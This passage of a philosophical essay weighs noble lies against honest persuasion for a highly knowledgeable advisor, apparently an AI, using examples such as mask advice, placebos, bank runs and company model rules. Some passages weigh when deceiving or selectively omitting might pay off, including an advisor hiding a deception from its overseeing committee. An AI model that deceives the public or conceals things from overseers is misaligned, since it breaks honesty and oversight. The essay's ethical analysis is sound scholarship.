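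A review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, which Lepoutre cites, comes closest to supporting his case. They found that giving a range of figures or admitting a gap in knowledge usually does not reduce trust, but that reporting disagreement among scientists consistently does.

Expressing doubt can also mislead. In 2025 the CDC, the American public health agency, replaced a clear statement that vaccines do not cause autism with one stressing that a link could not be ruled out. University of Copenhagen (2026) researchers tested the two versions on different groups in an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans. People who read the newer version thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to be vaccinated. The evidence against a link is fairly clear, so the newer version was misleading even though it sounded more modest. An honest panel likewise has to say how many members disagree and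 by how much, since "scientists disagree" can mislead as badly as a false claim of consensus.

How experts present a drawback also matters. University of Oregon's *Options can lower vaccine hesitancy for COVID-19, other diseases* describes an experiment in which some people were told how likely each side effect of a hypothetical vaccine was. Seventy per cent of them said they were likely to be vaccinated, a larger share than among those who did not get the numbers. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35 per cent of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that scientists' and politicians' statements had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 91 per cent of that group blamed statements they couldn't understand, and 61 per cent thought key information was missing. People don't always know what changed their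 minds, but a better explainer should be able to make such statements understandable.

### The four factors and the advisor

Lepoutre has human scientists in mind. The same four factors would apply to an advisor who knows far more than its audience, but some would matter less.

Complexity should matter less, because the advisor could search for an image that is both vivid and accurate. By the mid-1980s the ozone over Antarctica in early spring had fallen by about a third compared with the 1960s. "A third of the sunscreen over Antarctica has gone" is short, familiar and alarming, and it doesn't claim that there is a hole. Not every subject will have such an image. The advisor will also simplify more than anyone else, because it has to leave out more of what it knows. And because it usually knows a more accurate version, more of its simplifications will count as falsehoods by Lepoutre's definition.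 A schoolteacher who has never heard of quantum mechanics can innocently describe the atom as a tiny solar system, but a physicist who does so is choosing a description she knows to be less accurate.

The public's lack of knowledge should also matter less, because an advisor that talks to people one at a time needs to explain scientific disagreement only to those who take it as a bad sign. But on a subject that nobody else has mastered, professors would be as uninformed as everyone else, and Lepoutre's committee could not tell whether a falsehood did more good than harm. This shared ignorance would make an undisclosed falsehood easier to justify as necessary, but the oversight he also requires would no longer work, so by his own standards the advisor should probably not tell one.

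Urgency justifies less than it seems to, even for human experts. Governments set up the UN's climate panel in 1988, so experts have had decades to teach people that good scientists disagree. If experts hide their disagreements each year because there is no time to correct the misconception that good scientists don't disagree, they never correct it, and every apparently unanimous report makes it look more plausible. Lepoutre sees this danger and advises panels to describe consensus as only one sign of strong evidence. An advisor that could talk to everybody might correct the misconception in a few minutes per person. Conversations of about that length have weakened belief in conspiracy theories, though nobody seems to have tried them on this misconception.

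An advisor's knowledge helps least against speakers who spread misunderstanding on purpose. They can distort an accurate statement as easily as an inaccurate one, and they may have capable AI systems of their own. But they are also the most likely to expose a falsehood. Suppose that masking a disagreement wins over five people in a hundred if nobody notices, and loses twenty if somebody does. Masking it is then worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below one in five. An opponent who can use an AI system to compare a panel's announcement with its data may well push the chance above that. The advisor could hide a deception better than a panel can, but it would then also be hiding it from the committee.

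An undisclosed falsehood would be most useful to the advisor when a complicated danger appears suddenly, few people understand it, and others are already lying about it. Even then, the advisor would need a reason not to tell people that it is simplifying.

### Saying that it is a simplification

If Lepoutre's three methods work by making important features easier to see, they should usually work even on people who recognise the distortion. The colours on NASA's picture are just as striking to a viewer who knows what they stand for. The US Environmental Protection Agency now tells readers that the ozone hole is "not really a hole", and people still use the phrase without forgetting the danger. In the model of the teacher and the exam, the inattentive student also benefited from a simplified lesson, although he knew exactly how the teacher had simplified it.

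A good disclosure specifies what is wrong with the simplified picture. If an expert says only "This is a simplification", listeners have to guess whether the danger is larger or smaller than it looks. Four words, "thinner, but not gone", are enough to tell them. The disclosure may still have drawbacks, since some people will relax when they hear that there is no hole, and an opponent can quote the admission out of context.

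Masked disagreement is the hardest case, because the benefit comes from people believing that the experts agree. A panel that admits it is concealing a disagreement loses that benefit, but it may still have a real consensus to report. John observes that scientists often let a claim they personally reject stand as the group's position because they recognise that it meets a high standard of evidence. In that case the panel can say, "We don't all accept this figure, but we all think the evidence for it is strong." This is hardly longer than the misleading version, though Gustafson and Rice's review suggests that some listeners will notice only the disagreement.

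There may also be people who would take ozone depletion seriously only if they believed in a literal hole, as Lepoutre suggests, but he cites no experiment measuring how many there are. Researchers could show the NASA picture to two groups, add a caption about the thin patch for one of them, and ask both a month later how serious the problem was.

If the caption turned out to weaken the message, the advisor could delay it for a few minutes, much as a teacher lets pupils get used to a simple model of the atom before correcting it. The advisor would talk about a hole until the listener understood why losing ozone is dangerous, and then explain that the layer is only thin. The listener would be deceived briefly, but would know it by the end. A panel that speaks through the newspapers can't do this safely, because many readers would miss the correction.

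## Aims that accurate beliefs would defeat

An expert who talks about a hole in the ozone layer wants the audience to end up better informed. Other advisors have aims that would fail if everybody understood the facts perfectly. A clearer, shorter or more trusted explanation can't help these advisors, because people would act on the truth once they understood it.

Accurate beliefs can defeat an advisor's aim in three ways. When what is best for each person is bad for the group, informed people may harm one another. A benefit may depend on a false belief, as many doctors have assumed about placebos (pills with no active ingredient). A warning may cause the harm it describes, as when news of a bank's difficulties leads so many customers to withdraw their money that the bank fails. Plato's tale of the metals may be another example, if farmers who knew the truth about their birth would refuse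 to obey the rulers it describes as golden.

### What officials said about masks

The best-known recent example is the American advice on masks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 29 February 2020 the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that they were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, but that communities would be at risk if health workers couldn't get them (10News, 2020). Eight days later CBS News' *March 2020* (2020) quoted Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease expert, as saying there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". He said masks gave less protection than people thought and, like Adams, openly warned that buying them could cause a shortage for those who really needed them.

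In early April the government began recommending cloth masks in public. In a June interview quoted in The Hill's *Fauci*, Fauci said that "masks work", though not perfectly, and that medical masks had been in very short supply when the pandemic began. This can easily be read as an admission that he had lied, and Lepoutre writes that Fauci deliberately played down how well masks work, partly to prevent a shortage.

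Fauci may have believed his early advice on masks. On 5 February he wrote in a private email, quoted by PolitiFact, that masks were really for infected people and that a typical drugstore mask was not very effective at keeping out the virus. He had no reason to try to influence what the public bought in that email. In a January 2024 congressional interview, the House Oversight Committee's *Fauci Part 2 Transcript* (2024), he gave three reasons for his early position: officials expected a shortage, there was no good evidence that masks worked outside hospitals, and nobody fully appreciated how often people without symptoms spread the virus. He had his reputation to defend by then, but the email supports part of his account.

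Fauci probably believed most of what he said. The Surgeon General's emphatic claim that masks don't work is harder to defend. It was at least a convenient overstatement, since a lack of good evidence that masks work is not evidence that they don't.

It isn't clear whether the advice worked, either. CBS News reported on 8 March that mask prices were surging and that the country's largest manufacturer of surgical masks was struggling to meet demand, though people might have bought even more without the advice. In a July interview carried by Michigan Public's *Fauci* (2020), Fauci said the "mixed message" had been well meant but "detrimental" when officials later wanted people to wear masks. This was his impression, not a measurement, and President Trump had added to the confusion by announcing he wouldn't wear a mask himself.

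### When everyone understands and buys anyway

A defender of noble lies can set the history aside and imagine officials who know that masks work and that there are too few of them.

Suppose that in a town of 10,000 households, a box of masks is worth 5 points to any household that buys it. The same box would keep nurses at work if it went to the hospital, so the town loses 20 points for each box a household buys, or 0.002 points per household. Each household therefore comes out almost 5 points ahead by buying a box, whatever the others do. But if all 10,000 buy one, each gains 5 points and loses 20, ending up 15 points worse off than if nobody had bought any.

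Even if an advisor explained this flawlessly, a household that cared only about itself would still go out to buy masks. It would stay at home if it believed that masks were useless, so in this case the lie works better than any explanation could.

Accurate beliefs are still useful in this town, because most people care somewhat about others. Buying a box takes almost 20 points in total from the other households, so anyone who gives other people's losses more than about a quarter of the weight of their own won't buy one. But they can only make that choice if they know about the shortage and that masks protect nurses, so an appeal to fairness depends on the truth. The appeal won't persuade everybody, and some of those it does persuade may change their minds when they see their neighbours carrying boxes home.

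Binding rules can deal with the rest. A selfish household that would buy a box if it could would also vote to ban everyone from buying them, because the ban leaves it 15 points better off than a free-for-all. The explanation can therefore persuade households to vote for a ban even if it wouldn't stop them from buying. The town might also ration sales or supply the hospital first. Rules can also exempt a household nursing a sick grandmother, which might gain 30 points from a box, more than the hospital would, and so should have one. The lie would discourage that household too.

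Rules take time to introduce, and people who hear that one is coming may rush to the shops before it takes effect. A government can avoid this by securing supplies before it announces the shortage, which requires a few days of silence but no false statement. The United States could direct manufacturers under the Defense Production Act, but The Hill reports that Trump invoked it for medical equipment only around the time the national stockpile ran out. An official who has waited that long may find that lying is the quickest remedy.

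An advisor who knew more might have removed the conflict. Once the government recommended homemade cloth masks, people could protect themselves without reducing the supply for hospitals. An advisor who had known in February that cloth masks gave some protection, and that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, could have truthfully told everyone to make them.

### Placebos that patients know are placebos

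Doctors have long justified deceiving patients by arguing that a sugar pill brings relief only to someone who thinks it is medicine. In one survey of American internists and rheumatologists, about half reported prescribing treatments purely as placebos, believing they had no specific effect on the patient's condition.

In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues tested the argument on 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome, a chronic condition that causes abdominal pain and disturbed bowel habits. A doctor or nurse told all of them that the placebo pills were inert, like sugar pills, then spent about 15 minutes explaining that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body can respond to it automatically, that a positive attitude helps but isn't necessary, and that taking the pills faithfully is critical. The researchers randomly assigned 37 patients to take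 pills from a bottle labelled "placebo pills" and 43 to take none, and gave both groups the same attention.

After three weeks, 59 per cent of the patients given pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35 per cent of those given none. Symptom severity fell by 92 points on a 500-point scale with the pills and by 46 without them. A fall of 50 reliably indicates a meaningful improvement. Most patients seem to have believed the label. Of the 29 who said what they thought was in the pills, 22 answered "nothing" or named something like sugar or flour, and only one suspected a test drug.

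The trial was small and short. It recruited through advertisements for a "novel mind-body" study, which may have attracted people open to the idea. Patients also knew which group they were in, so those with pills may have wanted to please the researchers. Those without pills may have been disappointed, although 29 of the 38 who answered said they weren't.

Kaptchuk and colleagues had no group taking concealed placebos, so they couldn't tell whether concealment would have worked better. A later six-week trial, described in the protocol *Open-label versus double-blind placebo treatment in irritable bowel syndrome*, made that comparison with 262 adults. Symptom severity fell by 52 points with no pills, 91 with open placebos and 100 with concealed ones. Open placebos did better than no pills, and the difference between open and concealed placebos could easily be chance. But the results are also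 roughly compatible with concealed placebos reducing severity by nearly 40 points more than open ones, which is about the same as the advantage of open placebos over no pills.

The trial also did not test an outright lie, such as a doctor calling a sugar pill a proven drug, which might achieve more than the concealment did. *Genomic Effects Associated With Response to Placebo Treatment in a Randomized Trial* explains that a few other patients received real peppermint oil under the same concealment, so a patient who got unidentified pills might have been taking either the oil or a placebo.

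The open placebos were also not presented with complete candour. The script for the later trial includes the claim that patients on placebos often improve nearly as much as patients on real medication. That may be accurate, but in the first trial about a third of the people who took nothing also found adequate relief, so the comparison credits the pills with some improvement that would have happened anyway. A strictly honest doctor would mention this, and it isn't known how much of the benefit would remain if they did.

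Much of the benefit of open-label placebos, which patients know are placebos, seems to come from the encouragement given with them. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 trials with 4,648 participants. Open-label placebos improved outcomes by 0.38 standard deviations with an encouraging explanation and by 0.11 without one, although that difference could be due to chance. Self-reported outcomes improved by 0.39 standard deviations, but objectively measured outcomes improved by only 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the trials were small, and only two had a low risk of bias.

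Deception may do slightly more for measurable outcomes. Fendel and colleagues cite an analysis of deceptive placebos that found a small effect of 0.13 on observer-rated outcomes. But *Highlights from the 2013 Science of Placebo thematic workshop* describes an asthma trial with 46 patients in which measured lung function improved by 20 per cent with the drug, but by only about 7 per cent with either a concealed placebo or no treatment. Patients nonetheless reported 45 per cent relief with the placebo inhaler, nearly as much as the 50 per cent with the drug and far more than the 21 per cent with no treatment. Someone who feels better while their airways are still narrow may put off getting proper treatment.

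For pain and discomfort, then, placebos seem to need an expectation of relief, and that expectation isn't false if taking the pills brings relief.

### Warnings that come true because people hear them

Expecting harm can also cause it. A small bank owes 1,000 customers £1,000 each. It has £200,000 in cash and has lent out the rest in loans that will bring in £850,000 over the next year, so it can pay everyone if they wait. If it had to sell the loans this week, it would get only £425,000 for them. If all the customers demand their money at once, the bank will have only £625,000 to pay them, and the last 375 people in the queue will get nothing.

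A customer who understands all this will leave her money in the bank if she expects the others to, and rush to withdraw it if she doesn't. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model of bank runs in 1983. An advisor who accurately announces that customers are about to panic may ruin a sound bank.

However, more than one forecast can be accurate here. Say a bank has 1,000 customers and enough cash for 200 of them to withdraw their money. In an ordinary week 50 do so, but everyone else will join them if they expect more than 200 withdrawals. If a trusted advisor forecasts either 50 or 1,000 withdrawals, the forecast will be accurate. A forecast of 500 would be wrong, because it would lead all 1,000 customers to withdraw. An advisor who can predict how people will react can therefore truthfully forecast 50, and has no need to lie.

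After a bad enough rumour, people may queue to withdraw their money whatever anyone forecasts. The government then has to change what happens to those who leave their money in the bank. A deposit guarantee makes each customer's money safe whatever the others do, and if people believe the guarantee, it may cost almost nothing. In September 2007, customers queued outside branches of the British bank Northern Rock after the BBC accurately reported that it had asked for emergency support. The queues ended when the government guaranteed the customers' deposits.

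Explanation and guarantees can also work together. In March 1933, as bank runs spread across the United States, President Roosevelt closed the banks for a week. He explained on the radio how banks lend out deposits and said that only sound banks would reopen. Within two weeks of the reopening, people had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded. The economist William Silber gives much of the credit to a new law that in effect guaranteed deposits in the reopened banks. The guarantee was probably needed, since officials can hardly have examined thousands of banks properly in a week.

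If a bank's loans will never cover what it owes, a reassuring lie cannot save the bank and mostly affects which depositors lose money. Depositors who ignore the lie withdraw everything, which leaves larger losses for those who believe it and keep their money in the bank.

### Silence, and secrecy that people know about

A government may still have to keep a bank's trouble secret over a weekend, until a guarantee is ready. Staying silent instead of lying can give the secret away. If officials say that a bank is sound whenever it is, and say "no comment" when it isn't, then "no comment" will start a run. They can prevent this by announcing in advance that they never comment on individual banks, and keeping to it. Then, if one bank in a hundred is in trouble, a customer who hears "no comment" should still think the chance that hers is in trouble is one in a hundred. But under this policy officials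 can't reassure anyone when the news is good.

Drug trials depend on the same kind of openly declared secrecy. Patients agree beforehand not to be told which pill they are taking, so researchers can withhold this information without lying.

Even so, silence can hurt people. In autumn 2008 the Bank of England secretly lent nearly £62 billion to two large banks, RBS and HBOS, and disclosed the loans only a year later. Disclosing them at the time might have brought both banks down. But shareholders of another bank, Lloyds, voted that November to take over HBOS without knowing it had received these loans, and some later sued unsuccessfully.

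A rule of silence also has to exist before anyone asks. Suppose a finance minister has always talked freely about banks, and on Friday evening a reporter asks about one that the government will guarantee on Monday. The truth would start a run, and so would a sudden "no comment", but a flat denial might prevent one for two days. This lie could well pass the comparative test, since it is short, people have reason to believe it, and it only has to last a weekend. It would probably work only once, because on Monday everyone would learn that the minister's denials could not be trusted. An advisor with great foresight should have recommended the rule years earlier, but it might have started the job only that week.

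### Disagreements about interests and values

When some arrangement would leave everyone better off, as the ban on buying masks did, an advisor who can explain more can help resolve a conflict of interests by finding that arrangement and showing people why they should vote for it. This ability helps much less when somebody has to lose. If a town can prevent floods only by turning one family's farm into a reservoir, the family may understand the hydrology and still refuse to sell. The town can offer more money or use a legal power to buy the land, and both are honest. Telling the family that their soil is contaminated might be cheaper, but only because the lie would get them to accept less than a fair price.

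Disagreements about values often include disagreements about facts, which explanation can settle. Two parents who argue about closing schools during an epidemic may discover they mainly disagree about how much children spread the disease. Once they agree on that, one may still care more about the children's lost lessons and the other more about their grandparents' safety. Further explanation could help each understand the other's position, but it won't necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

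Fauci told the congressional investigators that health officials should explain the public health consequences and let the people making the decision weigh them against everything else. An advisor who lies to get around that decision can't honestly say that people failed to understand, because they may have understood very well and wanted something else. If their choice would seriously harm others, a government can forbid it openly, and people who disagree can then argue against the law.

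## Whether honest persuasion can be wrong because it is too powerful

The family who understood the flood plan and still refused to sell their farm had weighed the reasons and kept their own view. Suppose an advisor explained things so well that people hardly ever kept their own view after hearing its reasons. It could convince almost anyone of any true conclusion it chose with accurate arguments alone, whether about a well, a vaccine or a career, so it would have very little reason to lie. Many people would still find it alarming, and some philosophers would say they had good reason to.

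The more familiar view is that people should give others reasons instead of interfering with them. John Stuart Mill objected to compelling and controlling others but, as Cholbi (2016) points out, allowed reasoning with, persuading and even entreating them. If Mill was right, an advisor can hardly wrong anyone by arguing too well.

### When giving reasons is paternalistic

Tsai (2014) argues in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that offering someone good reasons can be disrespectful. In his main example, Claire has a month to choose between law school and a doctorate in philosophy. Her father Peter doubts that she will consider everything she should. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, job placement figures and testimonials, and makes clear that he wants her to choose law. Nothing she could say would change his mind.

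According to *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026), Tsai thinks three things together make Peter's treatment of Claire paternalistic. Peter distrusts Claire's ability to gather and weigh evidence for her own good, he conveys that distrust to her, and he intrudes on thinking she has to do independently if the decision is to be hers.

Claire might have looked up the same statistics herself, but when her father, Peter, gives them to her, she has to think about him as well as about law. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, quotes Tsai's distinction between the pressure of the reasons and the pressure Peter exerts by giving them. McKenna adds the case of Craig, whose doctor argues at length for an assistive device. The doctor doesn't have Craig's condition and can say little about how the device would fit into Craig's life, yet he decides which treatments Craig can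 get. McKenna thinks the doctor would fail to respect Craig's autonomy by pressing the arguments, even though Craig could rationally accept them.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with such persuasion. In *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), a reply to Tsai in *Res Publica*, Ryan Davis holds that it is wrong because it goes against the listener's will. On this view, if Claire had asked her father for everything he could find, his private doubts about her would hardly matter. If she had asked him to drop the subject until the weekend, he would wrong her by raising it sooner, however much he trusted her. An advisor could then avoid this wrong by asking people whether they wanted to hear its arguments. But a man who doesn't want to hear about arsenic may also decide what his children drink, and his wishes can't settle the matter for them.

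In *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, Bondy (2024) argues that Peter falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. If so, the example shows that people can give reasons badly, which is less surprising than the claim that giving reasons well can wrong someone.

Galley argues that every attempt to persuade involves some distrust, because nobody tries to persuade a person whose judgment on the subject they trust completely. It also involves some trust, because there is no point in giving reasons to someone who can't weigh them. For Galley, Peter's mistakes are ones of degree and manner. He brings too much material too soon, sounds too certain, and won't listen to Claire's reasons in return. Galley would object much less if Peter had thought only that Claire might have missed a particular article, and had been open to changing his own mind.

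An advisor who knows far more than its audience could avoid most of Peter's mistakes. It could wait, bring one article instead of thirty, and say truthfully that the decision belongs to the listener. Listening in return is harder, because the townspeople have little to teach it about how arsenic gets into groundwater, and pretending to have an open mind about that would be a small deception. But they know things about their own lives that it doesn't, such as whether an elderly neighbour can lift a full bucket out of a rain barrel, and its advice should actually depend on what they tell it.

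Galley also describes speakers who want listeners to appreciate their reasons but leave them no chance to argue back. An advisor with an excellent answer to every objection might have this effect even while sincerely inviting objections. After several answers, most people would stop objecting, some because they were tired rather than because they were convinced.

Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, raises a problem that better manners may not solve. People often keep a political belief for personal reasons, such as their friends sharing it, while taking pride in having reasoned well about it. A persuader who ignores the personal reasons is insensitive, one who mentions them openly ("you only think that because of your friends") is rude, and one who quietly works around them is treating the listener like a puppet.

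The town's leading families are a good test of this because they took the news about arsenic as an insult to the grandparents who dug the well. An advisor who tactfully tells them that nobody could have detected arsenic in those days quietly bypasses a personal reason. Calling that manipulation seems harsh if the remark is true and the families would welcome it just as much if they knew why the advisor made it. Marshall claims only a presumption against such persuasion. Other considerations can outweigh that presumption, and fully informed consent can remove the disrespect.

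### Leaving out true things

Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make him warier of her position, but she avoids mentioning them because she thinks that reaction would be a mistake. In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) calls this rational manipulation. Anna sincerely believes her conclusion and leads Bob to it with accurate reasons, but she also chooses his evidence for him. Breakey says this method fails a "sunlight test" because it works only while Bob doesn't know about it.

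Omission is often innocent. Breakey excuses a speaker who has only a few minutes and spends them on the points she finds most telling. He also excuses omissions that listeners can expect because of the speaker's role, as with a salesman, or a lawyer addressing jurors who know that the rules exclude some evidence. But lack of time is a poor excuse in a long conversation or after several short ones.

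Breakey's objection is a good one, but Anna's method is not really honest persuasion. If Bob assumes she has been frank, he ends up with a false belief about how one-sided the evidence is. McKenna makes a similar point about people who claim to set out the plain facts but present a highly selective subset of them.

Great knowledge makes this kind of omission more tempting, because an advisor who could predict which fact would put each listener off could leave out a different one for each. It also makes the omission less necessary, because the advisor can explain why a fact is misleading. Suppose a two-year study of 50 people who drank similar water found no harm, and the advisor expects it to reassure people when it shouldn't. The advisor can say, "One small study found no harm, but it lasted two years, and arsenic usually takes longer than that to make people ill." Some listeners will be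 reassured anyway, and the advisor will fail to persuade a few whom it could have persuaded by leaving the study out.

### When the speaker can predict the effect of every sentence

An advisor with enough foresight might be unable to avoid choosing what people believe. Suppose three in every hundred people who drink from the well all their lives will get cancer because of it. The advisor could tell a woman that three in a hundred will get cancer from the water, or that 97 in a hundred won't. Both wordings are accurate, but the advisor can predict that she will switch to rainwater if it uses the first and keep drinking from the well if it uses the second or says nothing. On this argument, the advisor manipulates her whatever it does, because it knows how she will respond to each option.

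By the same reasoning, telling a stranger which platform his train leaves from would be manipulation, since it is easy to predict where he will go. Nobody objects to this, because the stranger is responding sensibly to a fact about the train. The case of the well is more troubling because both wordings report the same fact, so something other than that fact determines what the woman does.

The advisor can reduce this effect by giving her both wordings and pointing out that they mean the same thing. It can also use a standard format that the townspeople chose before anybody knew the results, so that nobody could have picked it for its effect on her. Some influence will remain, since one wording still has to come first, but the advisor doesn't have to choose the wording that gets the result it wants.

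The argument does show that such an advisor can't excuse itself by saying it merely supplied the facts. It foresaw what each choice would lead to, so it shares responsibility for the result, even if it chose to say nothing.

### What the listener would think with more time

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes a standard for judging this kind of influence. He calls a person's conditions semi-ideal if she has received all the publicly available information relevant to a question and has had enough time to think about it. He counts an AI's statement as deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs away from those she would endorse in semi-ideal conditions, and as manipulative if it tends to do the same to her choices.

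Under this standard, the foreseeing advisor may choose the wording that gets the woman to switch to rainwater if she would endorse switching after a week with all the evidence. The standard depends on an AI system's effects, so nobody has to work out what the system believes or intends. Tarsney also wants to avoid letting AI systems steer people towards whatever is supposedly true or good, because he thinks this would in practice mean promoting the beliefs and values of developers or regulators.

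The standard is a less satisfactory guide to honesty, because a lie can meet it. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the well is dangerous, and in semi-ideal conditions she would put it at 70. An advisor who tells her that a sheep has drowned in it might raise her estimate to 99. That is 29 points from 70, but she started 50 points away, so the lie has brought her closer on this question. It has also led her to a choice she would endorse. The lie counts as deceptive only on other questions, such as whether there is a sheep in the well. Tarsney deliberately judges influence by the beliefs and choices it leads to, and those are what a noble liar is most likely to get right.

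An accurate warning can also count as deceptive under this standard. Suppose only the advisor has discovered the arsenic. The public records still suggest that the well is safe, so the woman would believe it safe in semi-ideal conditions, and the warning would move her away from that belief. The advisor can avoid this problem by publishing its evidence before it tries to persuade anyone, which would be a good rule anyway.

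The man who thinks the council invented the arsenic is a harder case. Tarsney does not assume that people in semi-ideal conditions reason well, so this man might read every record for a month and still blame the council. If so, an advisor that talked him out of his theory with a brilliant new argument would be deceiving him by this standard, even though his new belief would be true. Tarsney could reply that the alternative is to let somebody else decide which conclusions people ought to reach. That is a real danger, but few people would say the advisor had deceived this man.

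Even where the standard gives sensible answers, Tarsney estimates that using it to evaluate a single AI model would take at least thousands of hours of human work. He suggests training separate AI systems to detect misleading statements and add context to them. He also suggests requiring AI-generated content to be labeled with the model and the instructions that produced it.

### A mistaken advisor that everybody believes

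Honest persuasion requires only that the speaker believe what it says, so an advisor can be honest and wrong. An extremely persuasive advisor would spread its mistakes as effectively as its correct conclusions. Suppose it is right about 990 out of 1,000 disputed questions and persuades 95 per cent of its listeners whichever side it takes. On the other ten questions, it will leave almost all of them with the same false belief. Human experts make more mistakes, but they make different ones and persuade fewer people, so usually someone still disagrees with them.

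The danger is greatest on moral and philosophical questions, where no experiment or election result will reveal the error. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write philosophy by rewarding arguments that professional philosophers rate highly. This would reward whatever convinces philosophers, which only partly overlaps with good reasoning.

An honest but mistaken advisor is in one respect more dangerous than a liar, because the liar knows the truth and could reveal it later. But the honest advisor gives its real reasons, which can help others find the mistake. It can also try to leave people no more confident than it is. If it is 90 per cent sure and an hour's conversation has made a listener 99 per cent sure, it should spend a little longer on the reasons for doubt.

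In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna worries more about who supplies the arguments than about how convincing each one is. He expects AI's powers of persuasion to remain limited, because people are wary of anyone who might not have their interests at heart. That prediction now looks too confident, since AI has out-persuaded champion debaters, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. People think through disputed questions using a shared stock of arguments that journalists, academics and campaigners slowly produce. An AI system can produce huge numbers of arguments within minutes, and only a handful of companies can afford to build the most capable systems. Those companies could therefore determine which arguments most people hear, even if every argument was sound and every company meant well.

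McKenna also discusses Mill's warning that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even about that side. If nearly everybody took their arguments from AI summaries, eventually nobody in a society might understand why its beliefs were true. McKenna finds this a little alarmist, because it is not clear why people would stop thinking for themselves.

This objection also applies to a single honest advisor. Each citizen might have an excellent conversation with it and come to believe something true for good reasons. But they would all have heard reasons chosen by the same source, and nobody in the town would have thought of any others. If this is wrong, it wrongs the public as a whole, and no individual's consent can put it right.

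### Being convinced as a use of judgment

One defence of an irresistible advisor is that people exercise judgment by considering reasons and believing what those reasons support. Someone who follows a proof that there is no largest prime number can't go on believing that there is one, but we wouldn't say the proof overpowered her judgment. Likewise, if an advisor's arguments are sound and its listeners agree because they see that they are, the listeners have used their own judgment well, and being able to resist good reasons would not make them freer.

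This is convincing, but only for people who changed their minds because of the reasons. The definition of rational persuasion that McKenna discusses includes this condition, and he adds that a message full of reasons may persuade for some other cause, such as fitting the listener's politics. There is some evidence that this happens with AI. Landes reports that AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although bad reasons may have made it less persuasive. In the large studies of political persuasion, people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. An advisor can't claim that it has merely engaged its listeners' judgment if its reasons aren't why they agreed.

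The defence also leaves open whether it was the advisor's place to raise the subject. A man who leans over a stranger's crossword and says "seven across is *lantern*, look, it fits" has given her a true answer and a reason she can check, but he has also spoiled the crossword, because she wanted to solve it herself. Claire's choice of career is partly like this, because she wants the choice to be her own as well as a good one. Few people want to work out for themselves whether their water contains arsenic, so the objection from independence is much weaker there. It is strongest for decisions about the listener's own life and weakest for facts that affect everyone's safety.

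### Limits that keep the listener thinking

The most obvious limit on such persuasion is consent. An advisor could ask, "Would you like to hear why I think you're wrong about this?" and accept a refusal. For the consent to be informed, the advisor would also have to say that nearly everyone who hears its arguments ends up agreeing. Some people would then reasonably decline. Consent is harder to apply to a sign on a well, which people read before anyone can ask them, or to cases where one person's refusal endangers someone else.

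The advisor could also slow down. Claire's father could have left her the figures and waited a week, and an advisor could do the same and return only if she had questions. A week's delay does little harm when the danger is arsenic, which acts over years, but a failing dam doesn't leave even an hour to wait.

A stronger safeguard is to let listeners hear the best opposing case. The advisor shouldn't be the only one to write it, since it might unintentionally make the case too weak. It would be better to have a system from a different company write it, which would also help with McKenna's worry about a few suppliers if there were enough such companies. But some true conclusions have no good opposing case, and giving both sides equal time would then suggest a controversy that doesn't exist. Listeners can still hear the best opposing arguments, along with how few experts accept them.

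The best limit on persuasion for separating explanation from mere influence is a test of whether a method would work equally well for a falsehood. Researchers could have the advisor use the same method to argue for true claims with some volunteers and false claims with others, then tell everyone the truth. If a warm, confident manner raises belief by ten points in both groups, its effect doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. It is different when an advisor who says that water is contaminated offers to have a sample tested at a laboratory the listener chooses, because the test would undermine the claim if the water were clean.

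Most persuasion falls in between. On puzzles, GPT-5 persuaded somewhat more people when it was right, but it still persuaded most people when it was wrong, so most of its success didn't depend on being right. A better persuader might narrow the gap further, leaving only methods that rely on outside evidence.

A strict version of this test would rule out too much. The stranger at the station would have believed a helpful passer-by about any platform, so even those directions would fail. Ordinary testimony depends on the speaker's honesty, not on a method that works only for truths. The test is therefore most useful when the listener can't check the speaker's honesty, or when the speaker's mistakes would reach millions of people.

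### What AI companies ask of their models

The leading AI companies already ask their models to limit their own influence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It rules out white lies and false impressions created by selective framing. Claude may influence people's beliefs with evidence, argument and relevant appeals to emotion, but may not exploit their psychological weaknesses. Claude should also offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and help people reason for themselves. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the document treats this as a sign that something has probably gone wrong, which is close to Breakey's sunlight test. Claude should still state plainly what the evidence clearly supports.

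*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI introduced the February 2025 version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, where it asked its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. That version counts concealing relevant facts and selectively omitting viewpoints as steering.

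So both companies ask for more than accuracy. Under their rules, an AI system could explain the evidence about arsenic to anyone who asked, but it would be wary of trying to persuade a whole town of its own opinion on a contested moral question. That seems sensible, because a mistaken advisor would do the most harm on questions whose answers nobody can check.

However, the rules mainly restrict persuasion that users haven't requested. Both companies let users commission persuasive writing, such as a campaign speech, so a model that follows the rules may still produce thousands of arguments for other people's opinions. The companies also write these rules themselves, which does little to reduce the power that worries McKenna. McKenna also doubts that any agreed set of rules would end the arguments about AI persuasion. People who distrust a new vaccine will object to a chatbot that recommends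 it, even if it follows every rule, because they disagree with the health authorities about whether its claims are true.

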